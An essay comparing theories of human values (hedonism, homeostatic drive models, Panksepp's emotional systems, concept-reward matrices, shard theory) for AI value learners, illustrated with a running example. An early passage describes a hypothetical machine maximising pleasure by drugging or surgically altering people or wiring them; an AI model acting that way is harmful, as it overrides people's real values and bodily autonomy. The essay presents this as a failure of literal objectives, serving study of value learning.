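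Like the older theorems about utility functions, this one puts no limit on how complicated r can be. A pure pleasure-seeker and a person with 70,000 independent likes and dislikes could both satisfy all five conditions. Bowling and colleagues also did not show that human beings satisfy them. They respond to the evidence that people choose irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and they assume that the goals themselves can be stated rationally.

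### What a value learner would have to measure

If hedonism were true, a value learner would need to measure only pleasure and displeasure, and to forecast how much of each a plan would bring. It could start with questionnaires, facial expressions and body language, which Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots suggest as stand-ins for liking, though they add that a brain scan might be more accurate. The learner would also need a single scale for comparing different kinds of pleasure with each other and with pains.

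With those measurements, a learner following the hedonist's formula would stimulate the pleasure system directly. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a very powerful machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure, defined as the gloss that hotspots add to sensations. It could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything people feel. It might find it easier to alter their brains so that they get the maximum from one experience that takes few resources to provide, such as lying still on the ground. If its designers had defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal, it could fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number.

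In all of these cases, the machine would be following its instructions correctly by raising pₜ as far as it could and keeping dₜ at zero. Under the formula, dinner and friends matter only as ways of doing that. Mara's drug gave her 9 points an hour for one evening. A wire in the right place might give her 10 for the rest of her life, and a hedonist has to predict that she would want it if she fully believed the offer. If she believed it and still said no, the learner could be wrong about what she values even if it had measured her pleasure perfectly.

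## Theories with a few drives or emotions

A hedonist has to predict that Mara would want the wire. A drive theorist would point out that the wire won't feed her. On this view, her body has a preferred level for each of several variables, such as temperature, blood sugar and the concentration of salt in her blood. When one of them moves away from its preferred level, she has a need. Anything that brings it back rewards her, and she learns to repeat whatever worked.

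The American psychologist Clark Hull turned this idea into a formal theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Critics then found behaviour that it couldn't explain. Animals sometimes act before they need anything, for instance by eating before their energy runs low. People work for money, which doesn't itself feed or warm them. Food put straight into a vein reduces an animal's need as well as food it eats, but doesn't reward the animal.

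*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) revived Hull's theory by combining it with reinforcement learning. In the model, a fall in need is the reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns which actions and signals lead to it. For example, Mara can come to value money because it predicts dinner.

### From need to reward

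Let hᵢ be the present level of variable i, and hᵢ* its preferred level. If H stands for all the levels together, the drive is

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

In words, raise each deviation to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

With n = m = 2, D would be the ordinary straight-line distance from the preferred state. Keramati and Gutkin instead set n > m > 1, because the formula then fits four facts about behaviour. Larger portions of food reward an animal more, and any portion rewards it more when it is hungrier. Hunger makes things other than food less rewarding. Each extra mouthful adds less reward than the one before, so the animal prefers a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average amount.

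Their variables are all bodily, but the formula works for anything that has a preferred level, so Mara can have one variable for food and one for company. Take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose she is hungry, 4 units short of food and 3 units short of company. Her drive is √(4⁴ + 3⁴), or about 18.4. Dinner removes the food shortage and leaves a drive of √(3⁴) = 9, so its reward is 9.4. If she visits her friend instead, she is still hungry and her drive is √(4⁴) = 16, so the reward is 2.4. The drug changes neither level, so its reward is zero.

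| Option | Reward when Mara is hungry | Reward when she has just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and eat dinner | 9.4 | −9.4 |
| Visit the friend in hospital | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| Take the drug | 0 | 0 |

Before the first dinner she was below her preferred level, and a second full dinner would put her above it by the same amount, so eating dinner goes from her best option to her worst. Visiting a friend is worth almost four times as much after she has eaten, although neither her loneliness nor the visit has changed. A fixed number for "visiting a friend" couldn't represent this.

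Some evidence suggests that people and other animals have a preferred level of company. In *Acute Social Isolation Evokes Midbrain Craving Responses Similar to Hunger* (2020), Livia Tomova and colleagues had 40 people spend ten hours alone and, on another day, ten hours without food. After the isolation, part of the midbrain responded to pictures of people together much as it did to pictures of food after the fast. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* (2025), Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found neurons in mice that become active when a mouse is alone, and others that become active when it rejoins its companions.

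If this were the whole truth about Mara, a description of her with seven variables would take 16 numbers: seven preferred levels, two exponents and seven units of measurement. The units are needed because the formula has no weights, so the choice of units determines how many degrees of fever are as bad as a missed lunch. What dinner does to her blood sugar doesn't count towards the length, because it is a fact about the world, like the map of the maze.

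### Answers to Hull's critics

Keramati and Gutkin use an experiment with alcohol, which lowers body temperature, to explain why animals act in advance. The animals received an injection of alcohol every day after the same signal. On the first day their temperature fell well below normal, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves as soon as they noticed the signal. In the model, warming early is more rewarding because it keeps them closer to their preferred temperature over the next 24 hours.

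Slow digestion offers a different solution to the puzzle about food in the vein. An animal can't wait to digest a mouthful before judging it, so it estimates how much good the food will do from its taste and smell. It can't taste or smell food that bypasses the mouth, so it estimates the benefit as zero. An older experiment supports this. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water, and then the key stopped working. For one group, a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they switched to it until they had drunk enough. For the other group, the yellow key sent the same amount straight to the stomach, and they never switched. Animals make the opposite mistake with saccharin, because its taste leads them to expect a benefit it doesn't provide.

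Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal which maximises reward keeps its body stable, provided it cares less about later rewards. The argument is short if time runs in steps. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at each step, and γ the discount factor. The total discounted reward is

Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀/γ − ((1 − γ)/γ) Σₜ γᵗDₜ.

The animal can't change D₀, so when γ is less than 1, it can increase the left side only by reducing the discounted sum of its future needs. When γ is 1, the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last states count, so the animal would accept starving for a month as long as it ended up well fed.

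An agent can stay alive without wanting to, so survival doesn't need its own entry on the list. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its preferred level, with no information about which states were dangerous, and could move one unit up or down at a time. Over a million moves, it never went more than 40 units away, because each step away from that level was slightly punishing and it learned to turn back long before it got near a fatal state.

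But the theory has trouble explaining why people take drugs, or eat cake when they are full. The drug scores 0 in this table, compared with 32 in the hedonist's. *"Wanting" versus "Needing" Related Value* describes people who kept eating M&Ms in response to cues after they had eaten as many as they wanted. Keramati and Gutkin add a term T to the reward for very tasty food, on top of the reward for reducing a need. Their simulated animals then overeat and settle above the preferred level. A T of 10 would make the drug Mara's favourite option, whether she is hungry or fed.

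This saves the formula but makes it longer. T is a pleasure that serves no need, and the theory doesn't determine how large it is for cake, cocaine or a particular song. If each of them has its own T, a full description needs a value for every such source of pleasure in addition to the 16 numbers.

Some biologists also doubt that preferred levels exist. They think a steady body weight is just the point at which opposing influences balance, as the water in a leaky bucket under a tap settles at some height. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always describe such a balance as the lowest point of a function and call that point the preferred level. This works mathematically, but a level defined this way may not reflect what a person values. For example, somebody who lives above a bakery may settle at a weight that she doesn't prefer in any ordinary sense.

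### Rats that wanted salt

Experiments with salt give a strong reason to include the body in a theory of values. Rats with enough sodium dislike very salty water. In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (2009), Tindell, Smith and colleagues studied a cue that rats had learned to associate with this taste. When the rats lacked sodium for the first time, neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that responds to rewards, began to respond to the cue as they do to cues for rewards.

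Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, then tested whether 12 rats would approach such a cue. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

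After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a craving for salt, a state these rats had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt following it. The rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, though none had tasted salt since the injections. They were no more interested in the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third lever. Once their sodium had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, even though they hadn't tasted the strong salt solution again.

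A fixed stored association predicts something else. In the standard model, known as *temporal-difference learning*, the rat keeps a single number V for the lever and updates it after each experience:

V(lever) ← V(lever) + α[r + γV(next) − V(lever)],

where r is the reward that has just arrived, "next" is whatever follows, and α sets how fast the rat learns. After 50 doses of disgusting water, V is well below zero. Nothing in the formula refers to the rat's sodium, and V can change only when the rat meets a result that it didn't expect. So the model predicts that a salt-starved rat will avoid the lever until it has tasted the salt a few times and found that it likes it.

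In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed adjusting the learned value of a cue by a number, κ, that represents the state of the body. One version of their model multiplies the learned value by κ, and another adds log κ to it. Only the second version fits the salt result, because κ is always positive and multiplying by it can make a negative value more or less negative but never positive. In their simulations, the learned value of a cue for an unpleasant taste approaches −1.3. If log κ then rises from 0 to 2, the cue's value becomes 0.7 without any new learning.

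But κ can't be a general boost, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. The rat needs to remember what the lever predicts, as well as how bad it was. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rat keeps a sensory memory of saltiness and works out what saltiness is worth to it now.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives the same result if the rat has this memory. Suppose a dose of salt adds 2 units of sodium, and keep n = 4 and m = 2. For a rat at its preferred level, the drive rises from 0 to 4, so the dose is worth −4. For a rat that is 4 units short, the drive falls from 16 to 4, so the same dose is worth +12. The rat must already treat a salty taste as a sign of sodium, though, and that link is probably inborn, because the rat has never experienced salt relieving a shortage.

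The two models differ over the animals that warmed themselves before the alcohol arrived. Their temperature was still normal when the signal came, so a factor like κ, which reflects the body's present state, cannot explain why they did so. Keramati and Gutkin count this in favour of their own model, in which an animal can be moved by a need it expects to have.

The salt result has limits. In other experiments, rats that lacked sodium didn't return to an action that had once earned them salt until they had tasted salt again while deprived. Robinson and Berridge think the lever made the difference, because the rats could be drawn to it without remembering how they had felt about the outcome. If so, the same rat can be attracted to a cue for salt and indifferent to an action that earns it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that a salty taste normally pushed rats' dopamine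 neurons below their resting activity, but after sodium loss it excited them more than sugar did. It adds that salt may be the only food that can change from a punishment to a reward in this way; hunger makes bread more attractive, for example, but bread isn't usually disgusting to begin with.

Older studies support Robinson and Berridge's findings. Salt-starved rats returned to places where they had found salt, and drank more of an almond or banana solution that had once been paired with it. *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking* (Chang, Smedley and colleagues, 2017) showed that rats search less well for salt when experimenters switch off neurons in the region that Tindell and colleagues had recorded from. The main experiment used only 12 rats, so this agreement between methods matters more than any single figure.

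### Seven emotional systems

Thirst and salt hunger explain little of what people do in their free time. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for inborn sources of motivation that would also explain social life, and concluded that all mammals share seven emotional systems. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. The summary below follows *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016).

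| System | What it does | Where it is, in part |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Makes the animal explore, and helps all the other systems | Dopamine pathways from the midbrain |
| RAGE | Directs it against a particular threat | Medial amygdala and hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| FEAR | Makes it freeze, and later flee | Central amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| LUST | Leads to courtship and mating | Hypothalamus |
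| CARE | Makes it tender towards its young and others it loves | Hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes pain at separation | Periaqueductal gray, septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Leads to rough, friendly games in the young | Midline thalamus |

Three of the seven systems involve the periaqueductal gray, a small region in the midbrain, so they are overlapping circuits rather than separate organs. The list excludes hunger and thirst, which Panksepp put in a different class of feelings, though a hungry animal uses SEEKING to look for food. Some of the systems look like drives in Hull's sense. For example, a puppy that is too far from its mother deviates from a preferred distance, and getting back to her reduces the deviation. It is much less clear what the preferred level of RAGE would be.

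Much of the evidence comes from stimulating animals' brains with electrodes. In the 1920s the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess found that a weak current in the hypothalamus could make a calm cat hiss, arch its back and attack. Panksepp and others later found places in the brain where stimulation made guinea pigs cry like pups that had lost their mothers. Rats will repeatedly press a lever to stimulate the SEEKING pathway in their own brains, and they will learn to turn off stimulation that produces rage or fear. Panksepp thought this was important because an animal that works to start or stop a current presumably feels something when it flows.

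He and his colleagues also removed the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that is large and folded in people, from newborn rats. The rats still chased and wrestled with each other as they grew up, so PLAY seems to depend on older parts of the brain. This evidence doesn't show that there are exactly seven systems, because an experimenter can find circuits with a current but still has to decide whether two nearby circuits are parts of one emotion or two.

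### Mammalian values as a starting point

Sarma and Hay propose that human values have three components: human cognition, several thousand years of social and cultural history, and the values that people share with other mammals, which they take from Panksepp's list. They suggest building only the shared mammalian values into a value learner, which would then discover the rest by watching people and reading about them.

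Any learner has to start with some assumptions about what it is looking for. If these are roughly right, it needs fewer examples and does less damage while learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that knows a pet is nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. A robot that expected mammals to form attachments might look for signs of one before cooking the pet. It would still have to learn which animals the family was attached to, since, as Sarma and Hay note, the same animal on a farm can be both friend and food.

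Sarma and Hay also hope that people's values would be easier to reconcile if they came from a short list of basic ones. For example, if one friend wants Indian food because he likes spice, and another wants Italian because he likes noodles, Thai food could satisfy both. They think that many conflicts between cultures could be like this, and that a very capable machine might see solutions that we miss. This is possible, but the example works because neither friend cares about anything deeper than spice or noodles. Thai food wouldn't satisfy a friend who wanted to go to the Italian restaurant because he had proposed to his late wife there.

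The length of the full description depends on the third component. Sarma and Hay call many cultural values "derived entities" and suggest that they might, but need not, emerge by themselves as the machine develops. However, they also say that these values result from incidental history, and give the rituals around food as an example. A learner could not deduce from a mammal's brain that some people say grace before dinner, and would have to be told or read about it. Sarma and Hay imagine a machine with a mammalian core studying all of human literature and cinema. Current language models have been trained on something close to that, but they do not have a mammalian core.

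Turchin and Denkenberger find the general idea promising, partly because almost any animal would object to having its brain cut open. A learner that started with animal values would therefore already know not to study people's values that way.

### Disputes about the list

Turchin and Denkenberger also object that the choice of seven systems may be arbitrary, since there are probably other models of animal motivation. Paul Ekman, for example, had a different list of six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Both he and Panksepp include anger and fear, and Ekman's sadness is fairly close to Panksepp's PANIC/GRIEF. But only Ekman includes disgust, and only Panksepp includes care, lust and play. Ekman studied facial expressions while Panksepp studied brain circuits, so Ekman could easily have overlooked a motive that has no distinct expression.

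Sarma and Hay can answer that a starting assumption only has to be better than none. If the learner treats the list of seven systems as likely but not certain, it can add disgust after watching someone find a hair in her soup. No amount of observation would let it do this if it treated the list as complete.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a deeper objection. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constructs emotions as they happen, by interpreting general feelings of pleasantness and arousal with concepts learned from the person's culture. A pounding heart might become fear in a dark street and excitement at a concert. Barrett notes that a threatened rat may freeze, run or attack, and that these actions depend on different circuits, so calling any one of them the fear circuit is misleading. In *The Brain Basis of Emotion* (2012), Kristen Lindquist, Barrett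 and colleagues reviewed many imaging studies and found little sign that each emotion has its own brain region.

Supporters of Panksepp reply that brain scans are too coarse to separate small groups of neurons deep in the brain, whereas an electrode can repeatedly produce the same complete pattern of behaviour. The electrode experiments are good evidence for inborn patterns of behaviour but weaker evidence about human feelings, because rats cannot describe their RAGE for us to compare with our own. Barrett could accept that all of Panksepp's circuits exist and deny only that they are emotions.

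If Barrett is right, the inborn part of the description is shorter than Panksepp thought, and might need only two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal. But the learned part is longer, since it has to include the concepts that turn those feelings into pride, homesickness or dread, so the whole description may be no shorter.

It is also unclear how far the research can be trusted. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies, and only 36 percent of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Sarma and Hay raise this problem in a later paper, where they say that it makes the right theory of human values harder to identify but that the work is still urgent. With Adam Safron, they have suggested building better biological models of animal minds. The experiments on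 salt and on brain stimulation are more reliable than much of psychology, because the effects are large and several groups have observed them. There is far less evidence for extending the results from rats to human values.

Turchin and Denkenberger also ask why the list should come from mammals rather than from apes or all vertebrates. Sarma and Hay answer that the parts of the brain beneath the cortex, where these systems mostly lie, vary less between mammals than the cortex does. That makes mammals a reasonable group but doesn't show that they are the best one. Fish get hungry and flee from danger, so a list for all vertebrates would have strong evidence behind it but would cover almost nothing about friendship. Chimpanzees form alliances and compete for rank, so a list for apes might cover more of office life. But scientists know much less about the circuits involved, since few would be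 willing to perform the experiments on chimpanzees that they have performed on rats. A learner could use all three groups and be more confident in whatever they share.

### Curiosity, conviction and art

The drive formula doesn't explain curiosity. People who are warm, fed and in good company still do crosswords. But if everything about Mara is at its preferred level, D is 0, and any outcome that changes her state has a reward of −D(H + K), which can't be positive. The formula therefore gives her no reason to do anything except stay as she is.

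A drive theorist can add another variable, such as how much novelty a person encounters in a day. Boredom is then a shortage of novelty and confusion an excess, which seems right. Similarly, Panksepp's SEEKING system moves animals to explore even when they have no particular need. Neither idea explains why one bored person reads about black holes and another about the royal family.

Moral conviction is harder to explain, since it can work directly against the body. A hunger striker deliberately moves further from her preferred state every day. The theorist may say that a stronger drive outweighs her hunger, perhaps CARE for her comrades or RAGE at the people who put them in prison. This is often plausible, but he usually names the drive only after she has refused the food, so his explanation has the same problem as the hedonist's explanation of the soldier. Sarma and Hay would attribute more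 of her behavior to cognition and culture, including what she has read and her belief that some ways of treating people are wrong. A learner that knew only her seven systems would miss that belief and try to feed her.

The conviction might instead be a secondary reward, like money. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts that secondary rewards lose their appeal when they stop leading to other rewards. The animals gradually stopped pecking the green key when it no longer gave water, and people would stop wanting money if no shop would take it. Some convictions do fade once they no longer bring approval, but others last through decades of punishment. The model can't explain those unless something else keeps rewarding them.

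Art raises the same problem as curiosity, and people's enjoyment of sad art adds another. PLAY may explain why people enjoy pretending, and why a frightening story can be pleasant when they know they are safe. But people also pay to hear songs about separation, which is painful. The theorist can say that a sad song gently activates PANIC/GRIEF along with CARE, and that the mixture feels good. That may be true of sad songs in general, but it doesn't predict that Mara cries at one and finds another sentimental.

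Panksepp's list leaves the same gap in explaining her choice of evening. CARE draws her to the hospital, and FEAR may keep her away. Both are on the list, but how strongly each affects her depends on what hospitals have come to mean to her.

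## Theories with a matrix linking concepts to rewards

A theorist can start from what hospitals have come to mean to Mara instead of adding those meanings at the end. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposed that a person's values are concepts that abstract over situations in which she has received rewards, and that she then values these concepts, and the situations she connects with them, for their own sake.

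For Sotala, a concept is roughly a point or region in a mental space where similar things lie close together. People attach *affect*, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, to many of their concepts. He suggests that these feelings hold at least part of the brain's value function. If someone's stomach tightens when they think of a hospital, the feeling sums up what they have learned to expect from hospitals.

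Storing values this way is useful to a brain because no situation repeats exactly. An animal that learned about each situation separately would never learn enough, so it has to group situations that lead to similar rewards. Sotala points to a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it came to represent positions of similar value close together, even when they looked different on the screen. That system only had to raise its score, whereas people also form concepts because things occur together or because they are curious. Many of these concepts, such as "Tuesday" or "triangle", may have almost no feeling attached. They would be rows of near-zeros in the matrix and add very little to the length of its description.

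Sotala also cites a 1995 survey in which high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a 1996 survey he cites, Americans' feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their worldview. Both results fit his definition, but neither shows that the feeling came first, since a teenager who already smokes, for example, may come to like the idea of smoking.

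The definition has an advantage over a bare list of preferences, which gives no reason for any of them. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, a learner that knew only this preference would have had to ask every owner along the route for permission to fly. Congress instead made the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946, probably because a plane far overhead takes away almost nothing that people want from owning land. A learner that knew which rewards people connect with owning land could have found the same compromise.

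### The matrix as a formula

Neither Turchin and Denkenberger nor Sotala wrote the matrix out as a formula, so the one here is a reconstruction. Let aᵢ(o) be how active concept i is when a person thinks about outcome o, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. Let Mᵢₖ be the strength of the link between concept i and basic reward k, and wₖ(s) the weight that her present state s gives to that reward. Then her valuation of the outcome is

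V(o, s) = Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢ(o) Mᵢₖ wₖ(s).

In words, the outcome activates some concepts, which are linked to the basic rewards. Her state makes some rewards count more than others, and she adds up the weighted rewards.

Sarah Constantin described a simpler version in a blog post, *What's a good ontology?* (2015). She gives each concept a single value and multiplies it by how active the concept is. For example, standing a few yards from a lion activates "tan", "lion" and "danger", and "danger" presumably has the largest effect on the total. Splitting the single value into several rewards lets the person's state change the result. Creighton (2019), in *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, describes somebody who always drives the longer way round to save money, but wouldn't during a heart attack. His links to money would be the same then, but money would have a tiny weight compared with survival.

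Here is part of an invented matrix for Mara. When she is hungry, food has a weight of 2 and the other three rewards each have a weight of 1. After she eats, the weight of food falls to 0.

| Concept | Food | Company | Pleasure | Safety | Total when hungry | Total after eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Friend | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | −1 | −7 | −8 | −8 |
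| Drug | 0 | 0 | 9 | −3 | 6 | 6 |
| Being alone | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose that cooking fully activates "dinner" but only half activates "being alone", because she will have the radio on. The visit fully activates "friend" and "hospital", and taking the drug fully activates "drug" and "being alone".

| Option | Value when hungry | Value after eating |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and eat dinner | 19 | 3 |
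| Visit the friend in hospital | 4 | 4 |
| Take the drug | 2 | 2 |

She eats when she is hungry and visits her friend when she isn't, as the drive theory also predicts. But the matrix also depends on her history. The −7 is there because she once spent a bad winter in hospital. If she hadn't, the entry might be −1, and the visit would be worth 10 instead of 4. The same entry would affect what she thinks of a job at the hospital, a flat across the road from it and a novel about nurses.

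The drug scores far lower than it did under hedonism. Mara believes that this drug is harmless, but her concept of a drug still has a −3 for safety because of what she has heard about other drugs. If a doctor offered her the same substance as a medicine, a different row would become active and the total would change. A theorist trying to predict her choices would count this as a success for the theory, since people do react to how their options are described. Someone trying to learn what Mara really values might call her reaction a mistake.

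The formula is probably too simple because it just adds up the concepts, so "hospital" contributes the same −8 whether Mara goes alone or to see a friend. For many people, company makes a frightening place less frightening. The matrix could include every pair of concepts, but 10,000 concepts make about 50 million pairs, which would need about 350 million entries for seven rewards. More plausibly, Mara has separate concepts, such as "visiting the sick", for the few combinations that matter to her.

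Nobody knows how many columns the matrix should have, either. The sources of reward Sotala lists include food and physical pain, the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions, moral intuitions such as instant revulsion at incest, and perhaps the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness that some psychologists consider universal. He calls this list illustrative and expects a value learner to discover the sources of reward for each person.

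### How experience fills in the matrix

Sotala compares the way feelings spread to the way a reinforcement learning system updates its value function. The temporal-difference rule can show how this would work if it keeps a separate estimate for each reward instead of a single number. Write vₖ(x) for the amount of reward k that the concepts active in situation x lead a person to expect, which is Σᵢ aᵢ(x) Mᵢₖ. After each step, she compares what she expected with what happened:

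δₖ = rₖ + γvₖ(next) − vₖ(now),

and changes each entry in proportion to how active its concept was:

Mᵢₖ ← Mᵢₖ + α aᵢ δₖ.

Suppose somebody attacks a man on a street at night. Before the attack, "this street" and "darkness" both had entries of 0 in the safety column. If the attack is a reward of −10, α is 0.3, γ is 0.9, and he expects no further harm afterwards, then δ is −10. "This street" was fully active, so its entry falls to 0.3 × 1 × (−10) = −3. "Darkness" was half active, so its entry falls to −1.5, which makes him slightly uneasy on other streets at night.

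The next afternoon he crosses a bridge that leads to the street. Nothing happens on the bridge, but the street is now worth −3, so δ is 0 + 0.9 × (−3) − 0 = −2.7, and the entry for the bridge falls to −0.81. He has begun to dislike the bridge, even though nobody ever harmed him there. The other columns stay the same, so if the street has a good bakery, he will now have mixed feelings about the street.

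If he walks on and nothing happens, δ for the street is 0 − (−3) = 3, and its entry rises from −3 to −2.1. After enough quiet afternoons it will be close to 0 again. But if he turns back at the bridge, he never gets the experience that would correct the entry. Sotala describes a similar pattern that therapists see in people who fear snakes. Someone turns down a trip to the zoo because of the snakes, then grows anxious about situations where a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about anything that might lead to those situations.

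Separate columns also help explain the behavior of the salt-starved rats, which a single stored number couldn't. A lever can have one link to sodium and another to a disgusting taste, and which link counts for more depends on the rat's state. The rule doesn't explain as well why some values last long after the reward that produced them has stopped, since it would slowly return their entries to 0.

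Most people can't have learned all their entries from direct experience. Mara has never taken the drug, and few people with a horror of war have fought in one. She can partly fill the gap with concepts already in her matrix, because an unfamiliar drug activates "pleasure", "needle" or "addict" and takes some of its value from each. She also learns from what other people say and how they react. The update rule covers this kind of learning only if a friend's shocked face itself counts as a reward or punishment.

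### Values that depend on the context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a variant called *shard theory* in 2022. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley AI research centre where Turner then worked, they define values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or *shards*, that reinforcement creates. For example, somebody tells a joke, and her friend's smile activates her brain's reward system. Her brain then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell the joke. After many such events she has a friendship shard, which influences her decisions when a situation activates it.

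In Pope and Turner's picture, the active shards bid for and against plans. One can write this as

score(p, x) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) bⱼ(p),

where gⱼ(x) is how strongly the context x activates shard j, and bⱼ(p) is its bid for plan p. This formula is also a reconstruction. Suppose that Mara has a food shard that bids 10 for dinner and a friendship shard that bids 10 for the visit. If she decides in her kitchen, with onions frying next door, the food shard might be active at 0.9 and the friendship shard at 0.3, so dinner wins by 9 to 3. If she decides just after reading a message from her friend, the activations might be reversed, and so would the result. Neither her hunger nor her friend's illness has changed.

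The association matrix can imitate this, because a message from a friend makes "friend" more active. The main difference is that an entry in the matrix is an estimate of reward, while a shard is a habit of thought that past rewards strengthened. The matrix therefore implies that Mara cares about a plan to the extent that she expects it to be rewarding, but a shard can move her towards her friend even if she doesn't expect the visit to feel good. This helps to explain why people don't automatically want a wire in their pleasure centre, since someone who has never had the wire has no shard that favours it.

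Shard theory is more a research plan than a finished theory. David Udell's overview from the same year, *Shard Theory*, describes it as an attempt to explain how the history of reinforcement in people and AI systems determines the values they learn. The theory still has no agreed rules for counting someone's shards or for telling where one ends and another begins, so the length of a description in shards is even harder to estimate than the length of a matrix.

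*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal that learns to respond to a cue in one setting may not respond to it elsewhere. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular contexts. For instance, a woman who decides to become a vegetarian after reading a book may change what she eats at home, at work and at weddings all at once. If she had to learn separately in each context, she would need many small rewards in each one.

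### Attempts to measure the matrix

Psychologists have measured something like the rows of this matrix for an average person, but nobody has written down one person's complete matrix. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance for 13,915 English Lemmas*, asked people online to rate words from 1 to 9 for how pleasant and exciting they are and how much in control they make the rater feel. About 20 people rated each word on each scale. "Vacation" was among the most pleasant words and "murder" among the least. When the researchers split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average pleasantness ratings had a correlation of about 0.9.

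In 2025, Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada published a second version of the *NRC VAD Lexicon*, which has ratings on the same three dimensions for more than 55,000 English words and phrases. It contains about 165,000 numbers, more than twice as many as the invented matrix of 10,000 concepts and seven rewards. An older lexicon by Mohammad and Peter Turney is more like that matrix. It has about 14,000 rows, and its columns record whether people associate each word with anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. But these are emotions rather than basic rewards, and the entries are only yes or no.

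A full table of ratings could still have a short description if a learner could predict the ratings from what it already knows. Richie, Zou and Bhatia (2019), in *Predicting High-Level Human Judgment Across Diverse Behavioral Domains*, tested this kind of prediction with *word vectors*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on which other words appear near them in a large body of text. For each kind of judgement, such as how tasty a food is or how much people dread a hazard, they fitted weights that turn these numbers into a rating, then predicted the ratings of items left out of the fitting.

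The predictions did better than common measures of agreement between human raters. But averages are easier to predict than individual ratings, because one rater's dislike of beetroot, for example, cancels out another's love of it. Studies that predict the average pleasantness of words in this way usually report correlations between 0.7 and 0.9, so the coordinates account for roughly half to four-fifths of the variation. Martínez, Brysbaert and colleagues later found, in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Features of Multi-Word Expressions*, that the language model GPT-4o could rate the pleasantness of single words at least as accurately as earlier AI methods.

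So a linear map from coordinates to feelings, which was only an assumption in the invented example, works fairly well for averages over many people. The programs that produced the coordinates were trained only on text people had written. A learner with a good model of language therefore needs little extra information to reproduce most of an average person's likes and dislikes.

Even perfect word ratings would leave out much of what the matrix should contain. A rater gives "dinner" one number, though how much she wants it depends on whether she has just eaten. She also gives "hospital" one number, though having a baby there is very different from having an operation. And a pleasant word doesn't always stand for something important. People like the word "vacation" very much, but that doesn't mean they would give up clean water for one. To learn how Mara would trade one thing against another,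 a researcher would have to ask her.

### Weaknesses of the theory

Before publishing his definition, Sotala wrote a blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, listing what any definition of human values should do. After an anonymous reviewer pointed out that his 2016 paper lacked an evaluation, he assessed his definition against a similar list and openly acknowledged where it falls short.

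One problem is that the matrix can give inconsistent preferences. In any fixed state of mind, the formula ranks the options by giving each one a number. But those numbers change with what a person is attending to, because attention affects which concepts are active. If Mara thinks mostly about her friend, so that "hospital" is only half active, the visit is worth 12 − 4 = 8, more than the drug's 2. If she thinks mostly about the ward, so that "friend" is only half active, the visit is worth 6 − 8 = −2, less than the drug. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes the same effect with abortion, which feels wrong to many people when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman.

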